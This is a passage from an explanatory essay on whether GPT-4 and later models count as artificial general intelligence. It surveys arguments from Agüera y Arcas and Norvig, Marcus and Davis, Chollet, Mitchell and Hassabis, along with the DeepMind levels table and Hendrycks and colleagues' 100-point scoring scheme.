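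This is the ordinary-person reading, confined to text, so it comes closer than the *Noema* essay to what the 2023 polls suggest people had in mind. It assumes that a random human is the right comparison. GPT-4 beats a random adult on specialised questions mostly because the adult has never studied subjects such as organic chemistry or Portuguese contract law. The people who do such work have trained for it, and a random adult could train too. GPT-4 would beat a newcomer to almost any desk job in the first ten minutes. After six months, the newcomer would have learned about the clients, the filing system and which of the boss's instructions matter, while GPT-4 would still depend on the prompt for that information.

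The claim about "most" tasks also depends on how one counts them. GPT-4 would do better on a list of exam questions than on a list of everything an office worker does in a week. Demski did not give a count, so his claim is a plausible impression that tests could support or undermine.

One participant in the discussion granted that GPT-4 was a human-level AGI by the meanings of the words, but objected that this is a poor way to use them. The participant argued that humans are important because they are capable of open-ended technological progress, including building machines more intelligent than themselves. An AI could have that capacity without being superintelligent, and once one did, history would start to move at the speed of AI rather than the speed of people. The participant wanted a name for this turning point, and "AGI" seemed a reasonable choice. Someone in the thread replied, in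 line with Demski's position, that the distinction is important but that "transformative AI" would be a better name for it.

Both sides agree about what GPT-4 could do and disagree only about what to call it. Defining AGI as the capacity for open-ended progress is probably more useful for forecasting, but there is little evidence that the public meant this. Public First's respondents were more likely to judge an AI by its conversation than by whether it could make scientific discoveries. Open-ended progress is also the work of whole societies over generations. Very few individuals have ever contributed to it, and nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence.

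### The argument returns in *Nature*

The four academics who wrote in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, work in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They start with the idea of a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted by Feser (2026) in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. This is a softened form of the any-task reading, and they soften it further by comparing models with individual people, none of whom can do every task either. As Johnson explains, they also deny that general intelligence requires perfection, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond any human's. The resulting standard is fairly close to the ordinary-person reading, although some of their evidence is about matching experts.

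People who argue that general competence already made these models AGI do at least define the term. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave neither a definition nor a test when they announced in September 2026 that AGI was here, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in a text conversation. The middle level is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top level is revolutionary scientific discovery. They find that the best language models have reached the lower two levels, and they don't require the third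 because hardly any human reaches it. Their main reason for thinking this is enough, quoted in Daily Nous, is that when we judge other people's intelligence, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside anyone's head. They think refusing to do the same for machines would be a double standard.

### Objections to the word

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog reply, accepts that current AI can do many of the clever things that humans can and is not limited to one kind of problem, but objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" as equivalent to "AGI". People started to say "AGI" after marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all machine learning, and they often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence", so it brings to mind film and television robots such as C-3PO and Commander Data. The same objection applies to Agüera y Arcas and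 Norvig's everyday meanings, since a phrase can carry associations that its separate words do not. There is little evidence for these associations, however. Few people in the Pew survey thought first of robots or science fiction, though it asked about AI rather than AGI.

Daniel Story, a commenter quoted at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of general intelligence. They define it by what humans can do, but when critics object that some human abilities need a body, they call this demand an anthropocentric bias. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence nobody doubted. Story replies that if controlling one's movements is a cognitive task that humans do, a machine that can't do it falls short by their own definition. This is a fair criticism of how they argue, but it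 has less force against calling GPT-4 AGI in the public sense of the word, because Wikipedia's definition limited AGI to intellectual tasks before GPT-4 existed.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Other critics deny that good performance can show intelligence at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin asks readers to imagine a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. The table would pass any typed test, but no one would call it intelligent. He compares the problem to buying apples. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a sensible shopper would want more evidence after hearing that skilled people had been making imitations.

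No language model can be a table of this kind. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible messages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-4 therefore had to work out most of its answers instead of looking them up. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table and says his point is conceptual. He is right that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but this doesn't show that a system which has to compute its answers lacks intelligence.

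Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects to treating people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. Scientists do not fully understand how the human mind produces thought, but engineers do know that language models work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci holds that this explains the models' behaviour without any need to mention understanding. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does. But no computer program could provide that evidence, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. Saying that GPT-4 predicted tokens also explains about as little of how it solved a particular problem as saying that a person's neurons fired. Bergen himself told Johnson that researchers have built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

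Feser goes further, and compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However good their tricks become, they are not doing real magic, because their methods can produce only imitations. Computers, he argues, respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they can only imitate intelligence. He adds that a definition based on tasks fits both real intelligence and a copy, just as "a yellow metal" fits both gold and pyrite. If he is right, no computer can ever be intelligent, including GPT-4, whatever it can do. But nearly all public definitions of AGI are about what a system can do, so a person could agree with him and still want to know whether the imitation can do their job.

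Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to treat a language model's humanlike text as evidence of thought. Developers build these models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so the same standard is used to design the system and to judge it. This is a serious objection to the Turing test, and so to the lowest of the three levels of evidence. It is much weaker against problems with checkable answers, since a proof is right or wrong however human it sounds. Salvaggio allows something similar for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. He also thinks the public often takes "AGI" to imply a machine that is aware of what it knows, though he gives no survey evidence for this. If he is right, none of these arguments would show that GPT-4 was AGI in the public sense.

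### Flexibility and goals

Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accept that behaviour matters but argue that Chen and colleagues looked at the wrong behaviour. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, and they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. High scores on fixed tests are weak evidence of such competence, especially when developers train models on similar questions.

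One of their examples is a study that asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was flagged in the material. This difference would not show in the verdicts alone, and it could matter a great deal to anyone who relied on them. But many people also judge uncertainty poorly, so the finding counts against AGI only if the standard includes that kind of reliability.

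Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, gives another example in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on his blog Leiter Reports. He says language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes have political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, and a model trained only on the opinions isn't exposed to those reasons. A commenter asked whether this made the models unintelligent or merely ignorant. It is probably closer to ignorance. Law students have the same gap, but those who become judges can fill it through experience.

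Chen and colleagues concede that current models do not form their own goals or act without a prompt. They reply that intelligence doesn't need autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as accurate but answering only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, objected that on one plausible view, general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change. Who is right depends on the reading of AGI. The generality reading doesn't require a system to set its own goals, but OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, so even a perfect oracle would fail the economic reading.

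### How far back the argument reaches

Chen and colleagues wrote about the models of early 2026. Johnson's description of their case names only one model, GPT-4.5, a successor to GPT-4. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real humans for human.

Chen and colleagues' evidence of expert ability does not extend to GPT-4, which was far below olympiad standard in mathematics. GPT-4 could certainly hold an adequate conversation, which belongs to the lowest level of evidence. Chen and colleagues also say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide. One could argue from this that GPT-4's conversation and its bar exam result were already enough, but they do not take their argument that far. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini came close to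 this view in February 2026, when he commented on Leiter Reports, without giving an argument, that the claim of human-level intelligence had been true "for more than two years". That would make it true before February 2024, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model.

Under the arguments from breadth, Gemini 1.5 Pro has at least as good a claim to being AGI as GPT-4. It could also take on new tasks from a prompt, and it accepted audio and video, which gave it more of the range that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig described. Sora has almost no claim, because it was a narrow system under the distinction between narrow and general AI that Agüera y Arcas, Norvig and Demski all use, even though it could depict a very wide range of subjects.

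## The case that unreliability and narrow learning ruled them out

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied to the *Noema* essay about a week after it came out. They granted that the models had remarkable abilities, but saw "zero justification" for calling them generally intelligent. Most of their evidence is about how often the models failed at things people find easy. François Chollet had already made the more general argument that skill is not the same as intelligence, and Melanie Mitchell had argued that a machine can pass a human exam without having the ability the exam is meant to measure.

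### Whether the essay lowered the bar

Marcus and Davis first object that the essay sets a lower standard than the people who coined the term did. Their own standard is a definition that Marcus wrote after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, both of whom, he says, accepted it. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus writes that AGI has to be "flexible and general" and at least about as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence.

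The definition's date matters because someone writing after GPT-4's release could have designed a definition to exclude it. Marcus gives the date there as May 2023, two months after the release. But his posts from 2023 put it in 2022, around the time he offered, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, to bet against Musk's prediction of AGI by 2029. The earlier date is more likely, so the definition probably wasn't a reaction to GPT-4, though it is still about 20 years younger than the term.

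Marcus and Davis asked Legg on X whether he accepted the *Noema* argument. In their paraphrase, his reply was diplomatic and more optimistic than their own view but clearly confirmed that the essay had lowered the bar. This fits what Legg had written shortly before. Marcus (2023), in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, quotes him as defining AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and as saying that it was not too far off. Legg's definition is close to the ordinary-person reading, and he evidently thought no model had met it yet.

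Marcus accused Legg of lowering the bar too. Legg had said that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it, and he took this as a sign of progress. Marcus replied that humans are terrible at multi-digit arithmetic, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human. He wanted an AGI to do what people ask, and to recognize and decline what it can't do.

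Legg has a point, because requiring a calculator's reliability would disqualify everybody. Marcus's own definition requires only reliability comparable to a human's. Knowing one's limits is a fairer requirement. An adult who can't multiply two five-digit numbers in their head will usually say so or find a pen, whereas GPT-4 often stated wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

### Competent or reliable

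Marcus and Davis also reject the claim that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task". Their counterexamples include answering questions, writing factual prose, summarising, checking whether a claim is true, cross-examining a hostile witness, and reading and understanding a whole book. They say the models could not count, reason reliably about family relationships or follow the rules of chess, although the training text presumably explained all three. They also say the models were worse at five-digit multiplication than Marcus's nine-year-old.

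Cross-examining a hostile witness is one of the weaker examples. Few adults could do it, and the result would be hard to score, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could say that their claim never covered it. Reading a book is a stronger example, because most literate adults can do it, while a book would not fit into GPT-4's standard context window. Gemini 1.5 Pro removed that limit four months later, though fitting a book into the window does not guarantee understanding it. The most damaging examples are summaries and factual prose, because an ordinary adult can summarise a short article without making things up, and people wanted the models to do this sort of office work.

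Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were impressed that a model could often do a task, while Marcus and Davis wanted to be able to trust it. The two sides could disagree about the same model because Marcus and Davis did not give failure rates and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not define "competently".

Unreliability matters more in longer jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrects, will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). People make mistakes at least as often in many jobs, but they notice many of them and go back to fix them. Unreliability is therefore a much bigger problem when a system is supposed to replace a person than when a person checks every answer. It is a strong objection to calling GPT-4 AGI on the economic reading, but a weak one on the generality reading, which has little to do with quality.

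Later systems have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, October 2026) described AI that could solve difficult mathematical problems but still make basic logical mistakes and confidently give wrong answers.

### Unknown routes and general-purpose tools

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the models already had the most important parts of AGI. Marcus and Davis answer that nobody can know which parts matter most until somebody has built AGI. For example, planning with a detailed, lasting model of the world might turn out to be essential. They cite work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati showing that language models plan poorly, and they take the models' invented facts as a sign that the models are also bad at maintaining a world model.

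This is a good reply to the claim about the "most important parts", but it applies to Marcus and Davis too. If nobody knows the route, they can't be confident that AGI is "at least a few paradigm shifts away", which they think more likely than not. The reply also doesn't work against someone like Demski, who thinks GPT-4 was already AGI and the route is therefore known.

Their next argument is that a thing can be useful for many purposes without being intelligent. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and other people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and became a place to shop. Neither is AGI, but neither is much like GPT-4. A programmer has to write software before a graphics chip can do a new job, while anyone could give GPT-4 a new job by describing it in a sentence.

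Marcus and Davis add that if language models were AGI, everybody would presumably use them for everything, yet people working on robotics, planning and game playing mostly used other methods. But people would fail the same test. A bank uses a computer instead of clerks to do a million sums, and this doesn't show that clerks lack general intelligence.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task reveals little about a system's intelligence unless we know how it got the skill. This argument would apply even to a model that never made mistakes. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. Engineers can give a program the same strength by building in knowledge of the game or supplying unlimited practice, which Chollet calls "buying" skill.

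He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for priors (the knowledge it starts with), experience (how much it practises) and generalisation difficulty (how different the real task is from the practice). If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

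Chollet gives generalisation difficulty a mathematical definition. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs well enough on the real task, and *T* the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the practice examples. *H*(*S*) is the length of *S*, and *H*(*S* | *T*) is the length of the shortest program that can produce *S* when given *T*. The difficulty is then

*H*(*S* | *T*) / *H*(*S*)

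If *S* is 1,000 bits long and 50 bits are enough to turn *T* into *S*, the difficulty is 0.05, and a system that has mastered the practice examples has almost solved the task. If it takes 900 bits, the difficulty is 0.9, and the system has to work out nearly everything. No general method can calculate these lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for giving GPT-4 a score.

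On this view, GPT-4's knowledge of law and languages was weak evidence of intelligence, because it had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its in-context learning seems to be better evidence, since a few examples were often enough for it to pick up a task. But it could also draw on its pre-training, and outsiders couldn't tell how new the task was. Chollet designed puzzles to avoid this problem. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, which requires no specialist knowledge.

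People often accuse AI critics of moving the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. Chollet can answer this charge well because he published his definition more than three years before GPT-4. He also explains why people change their minds about tests. They thought good chess required intelligence because it does in humans, until a chess program showed them that machines could play well by other means. This is reasonable, though a critic could use the same explanation to dismiss any test that a machine passes. Chollet guards against that by keeping the definition fixed while the tests change.

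Chollet's definition doesn't disqualify ordinary people, because he uses human learning as the reference point. It is less clear that the definition matches what the public meant by AGI. Chollet does not present it as the only correct one, and he agrees that performance is a good measure when people only want the task done. A business that needs letters translated won't care how many books the translator had to read first. But Wikipedia's 2022 definition did include the ability to learn any intellectual task. By that standard, GPT-4's inability to keep what it learned counted against it, but its inefficient training did not.

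### What an exam score shows

Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, raises a similar doubt about GPT-4's exam results. A bar exam samples a small part of what a lawyer needs to know, and examiners assume that a candidate who does well on it could handle the rest. Mitchell gives three reasons this assumption may fail for a language model.

GPT-4 may have seen the test questions during training. OpenAI searched the training data for exact matches with parts of the questions, but this would miss reworded versions. On one coding benchmark, GPT-4 did much better on problems published before 2021 than on later ones, which suggests that the older problems were in its training data. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* raised the same suspicion about OpenAI's tests and argued that human exams would be a poor measure of a language model even if the model had not seen the questions.

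The model may also fail when someone rewords a question. A business school professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on a question from his final exam. When Mitchell wrote another question that tested the same concept, ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. She also gave GPT-4 a variant of one of the Microsoft team's physical reasoning tests, and it "failed badly".

Finally, a system can get right answers by using a shortcut. Mitchell describes one that classified images of skin tumours correctly partly by looking for a ruler, because photographs of malignant tumours were more likely to include one. Another system reached human level on a reasoning benchmark by exploiting keywords such as "not", since answers containing them were more likely to be correct.

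People also cram from old exam papers, and some do badly when a question looks unfamiliar, but the problem is much worse for models because no student can memorise a large part of the internet. Mitchell's argument shows that a high score isn't enough to prove an ability, but not that GPT-4 lacked the ability. Her retests are only a handful of examples, and the Microsoft team had used a different version of GPT-4. She recommends giving a model many variations of each question, as psychologists do with children.

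The first of her objections does not apply to some later achievements. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. The problem was unsolved, so the training data could not have contained the answer. Sensitivity to wording has lasted longer. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that models which won gold medals at the mathematical olympiad could still get elementary mathematics wrong "if you pose the question in a certain way" (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*).

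### A fault in the models or in the approach

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the Google Brain project, called the progress in language models "wildly exciting". But in *AGI Progress Report*, he judged the models of the time "far from AGI" by Wikipedia's definition, because humans could learn many things that AI could not. He compared the models' superhuman abilities to a calculator's skill at arithmetic. He also thought AGI might take 50 or 100 years to reach. That now looks far too long, but he could still have been right about the models he was describing.

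Other critics blamed the whole approach. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes simple tasks that the models of early 2025 failed. One was a puzzle with six tiles on a three-by-three board. Several models made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 called its 30-move solution the shortest, when 15 moves were enough. Claude found the 15-move solution by writing a program, but only after it was asked how to solve such puzzles in general. The post concludes that language models can't handle real novelty without a breakthrough. It adds that later success on the same tasks wouldn't count against this view, because developers could train models for them.

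Discounting success on published puzzles is sensible, but the claim then needs testing on new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation Chollet co-founded, introduces a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions or stated goal. The leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

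This is good evidence that language models can overcome the weakness, though developers may have trained them on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that one model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games than it had on the public benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that Chollet's puzzles may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

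*ARC-AGI-3* also suggests that the older models did badly because a basic language model mostly retrieves and blends patterns from its training. On this account, models began to adapt to new problems only when developers got them to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. GPT-4 and the original Gemini 1.5 Pro came before that change. If this explanation is right, the critics were right about those two models but too pessimistic about what the approach could achieve.

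### The full range of human abilities

Hassabis has a stricter standard than Legg's. Mitchell (2024) quotes him as saying that AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In February 2026 he said AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, including creativity and long-term planning, and he repeated this requirement in October. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes an "Einstein Test" he has proposed, in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

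In October 2026, Hassabis thought AGI was still two to three years away. By his standard, even the much stronger systems of late 2026 were not AGI, and the models of 2023 were further from it. GPT-4 had all the weaknesses he listed in February: it was inconsistent, planned poorly, did not learn after training and had no record of asking important new scientific questions.

Hassabis's standard is a demanding version of the any-task reading. Almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed the Einstein Test, so a system could fail it and still be as capable as a typical adult. Hassabis denies that people are inconsistent in the way models are. He told an interviewer that experts don't make mistakes on trivial problems in their field, according to Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026). That is roughly true, though experts do sometimes make such mistakes. He also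 complained that general models played chess at almost amateur level, but most people who play chess are at about that level too.

He also doesn't think that language models were a mistake. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, but that large models of this kind would certainly be a key component. In the *Noema* argument, then, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig may have been right that an important part of AGI already existed, and Marcus and Davis may have been right that other parts were missing.

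Continual learning is probably the most important ability missing for AGI in the public sense. In February 2026, Hassabis still described current models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (quoted in Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). Nearly everyone learns from experience every day, whereas deriving general relativity is not an ordinary human ability. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. But they would struggle in most jobs, however well they could reason about what was in front of them. GPT-4's inability to learn from experience is therefore a weak reason to deny that it was intelligent, but a much better one to deny that it could do most mental work as well as a typical adult.

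## The case that AGI is a matter of degree, or has no fixed meaning

The arguments over GPT-4 so far have treated AGI as something a system either is or isn't. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems by level instead, and two years later a larger group proposed a score out of 100. Other writers think asking whether AGI has arrived is a mistake, because no particular level of ability makes a sudden difference to the world.

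### A grid of levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI and similar ideas, from the Turing test to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay. They agreed with the essay that generality is essential, but objected that a model does not yet perform well enough if the code it writes or the mathematics it does is not reliably correct. Their scheme rates systems on both generality and performance.

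Generality has only two values. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels, and Morris and colleagues gave examples for each:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
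| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

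From level 2 upwards, systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill. When the task is writing English, for example, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most tasks, so it can be much better at a few.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were "competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only "emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall.

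Morris and colleagues' placement of ChatGPT was an informed opinion rather than a measurement. They described their placements as approximate and did not propose a benchmark. They also declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. The placement was generous in one respect, because they count the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, and ChatGPT could learn them only within a conversation.

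A separate scale measures autonomy, or how much of the work people hand over to the system. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are no AI, AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an independent agent. Morris and colleagues thought Emerging AGI would probably suit the consultant's role, for example summarising documents when someone asks. They kept this scale separate because people may choose to supervise even a very capable system closely. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

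Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a different scale with several levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. The objection is reasonable, because Morris and colleagues' scheme was meant to replace a yes-or-no question. ChatGPT could do many more kinds of task than Siri and far fewer than a person, but the scheme's grid has no column for systems in between.

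### One table, two verdicts

Both sides of the argument can cite this table. Those who think GPT-4 was AGI can point out that ChatGPT's label includes the word "AGI", and that Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI in the same category. Critics can point to the next row, which lists no general system, and to Morris and colleagues' remark that Competent AGI best matches many earlier definitions. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's standard higher still, at level 4.

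The word "emerging" is ambiguous, since an emerging writer is already a writer but an emerging consensus may not be a consensus yet. Specialists have also read the table differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take it to mean that systems of about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI, whereas *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* takes it to mean that current systems were competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level. The table does list language models as competent narrow AI for a few tasks, but it also lists ChatGPT as Emerging AGI.

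The two sides agree more about what GPT-4 can do than about whether it counts as AGI. Level 1 requires a system to do about as well as an unskilled person, which is almost exactly what Demski claimed for GPT-4 when he compared it with a random human. Morris and colleagues would accept much of his description but still say that most people use "AGI" to mean a more capable system.

Shane Legg, one of Morris's co-authors, has since described a simpler scale. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that the scale begins with minimal AGI, an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later.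 On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Minimal AGI is close to the ordinary-person reading. In late 2026, Legg still saw a substantial chance that nobody would build it before 2028, so he can hardly think GPT-4 had already reached it.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (October 2025) tried to replace this kind of judgement with a number. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Gary Marcus. Two of the 33 explain in AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that people can't properly compare forecasts of AGI without a testable definition.

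They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely tested map of human mental abilities. Researchers built it up over more than a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. Almost all the major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted tests for each, and made each worth 10 points. A total of 100 means AGI. They scored two models:

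| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spotting letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
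| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 did best on general knowledge. It got full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, and nothing for culture, where some of the questions use pictures and music. It also got full marks for writing, from single sentences to essays. It lost points in reading and proofreading because it handled individual letters poorly and its context window was too small for long documents.

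In mathematics, GPT-4 earned both points for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and nothing for geometry or calculus. It got full marks for arithmetic despite struggling to multiply five-digit numbers, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score above 95% on a set of school word problems as sufficient evidence. It received 4 of the 6 points for recalling ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. Its working-memory points were all for text, and its speed points were for reading, writing and simple sums.

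### Where GPT-4 got nothing

Two of GPT-4's four zeros, for vision and hearing, are scores for the text-only version that the public first used. A version that accepted images might have earned a few points. If it had matched GPT-5's 2 points for perceiving images, its total would have risen to 29.

GPT-4 also lost 8 of the 10 points for working memory because it could not see or hear. Leaving out those 8 points and the 20 for vision and hearing would remove most of the tests of sight and sound, but GPT-4 would still have scored only 27 out of 72, or 37.5%.

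GPT-4's zero for reasoning means that it missed every pass mark, not that it could never reason. It could score zero and still suggest a sensible way to stack eggs. The 2 points for working out what other people know or believe require at least 87.5% on one test and 85.4% on another, which are the human levels. The planning point requires at least 90% on each of two tests. Induction, or working out a hidden rule, is worth 4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with two private sets of visual puzzles, which they also describe in words. A model that does worse than the average person gets nothing, so about half of all people would too.

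The zero for long-term memory storage is the most informative score. In a typical test, the system has to recall the ending of a novel draft the user showed it the day before, or keep following a format they agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-4 couldn't do this at all, and neither could GPT-5, whose total score was more than twice as high. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia and regard long context windows as a workaround.

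The definition's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the two models Hendrycks and colleagues tested, so there are no official scores for the systems of late 2026, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Sora. In early 2026, Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if developers set it up to work as an agent, but he strongly doubted that it would reach 100%. Gemini could probably have earned some points for vision and hearing that GPT-4 could not. Sora would have been unlikely to earn more than the 3 points for generating images and video.

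### What other weights would do

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight partly because they did not know which matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning scores predict scores on other mental tests well, but that may not be true of AI. Equal weights still have strange results. Speed counts as much as reasoning, and moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth 1 point, the same as planning.

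To see how much the choice matters, write *s* for a model's percentage on each ability and *w* for that ability's weight, with the ten weights adding up to 1. The total is

*T* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*s*₁₀

GPT-4's percentages, in the order of the table, are 80, 60, 40, 0, 20, 0, 40, 0, 0 and 30. With every weight at 0.1, *T* is 27%. If all the weight went to the abilities where GPT-4 scored zero, *T* would be 0%, and if it all went to general knowledge, *T* would be 80%. Nobody would seriously propose either weighting, but if each weight could vary from half to twice its present value, *T* could be anywhere from 13.5% to 42.5%.

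So 27% is not a precise measurement of how close GPT-4 was to AGI. But no weighting of the ten abilities could bring GPT-4's score to 100%, because it didn't reach 100% on any of them. Nor could any weighting put it ahead of GPT-5, which did at least as well on every ability. Someone could get GPT-4 to 100% by keeping only the smaller skills at which it got full marks, such as essay writing, but then the test would no longer measure generality.

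A weighted average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks it shouldn't, because a chain of mental work can fail at its weakest link. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

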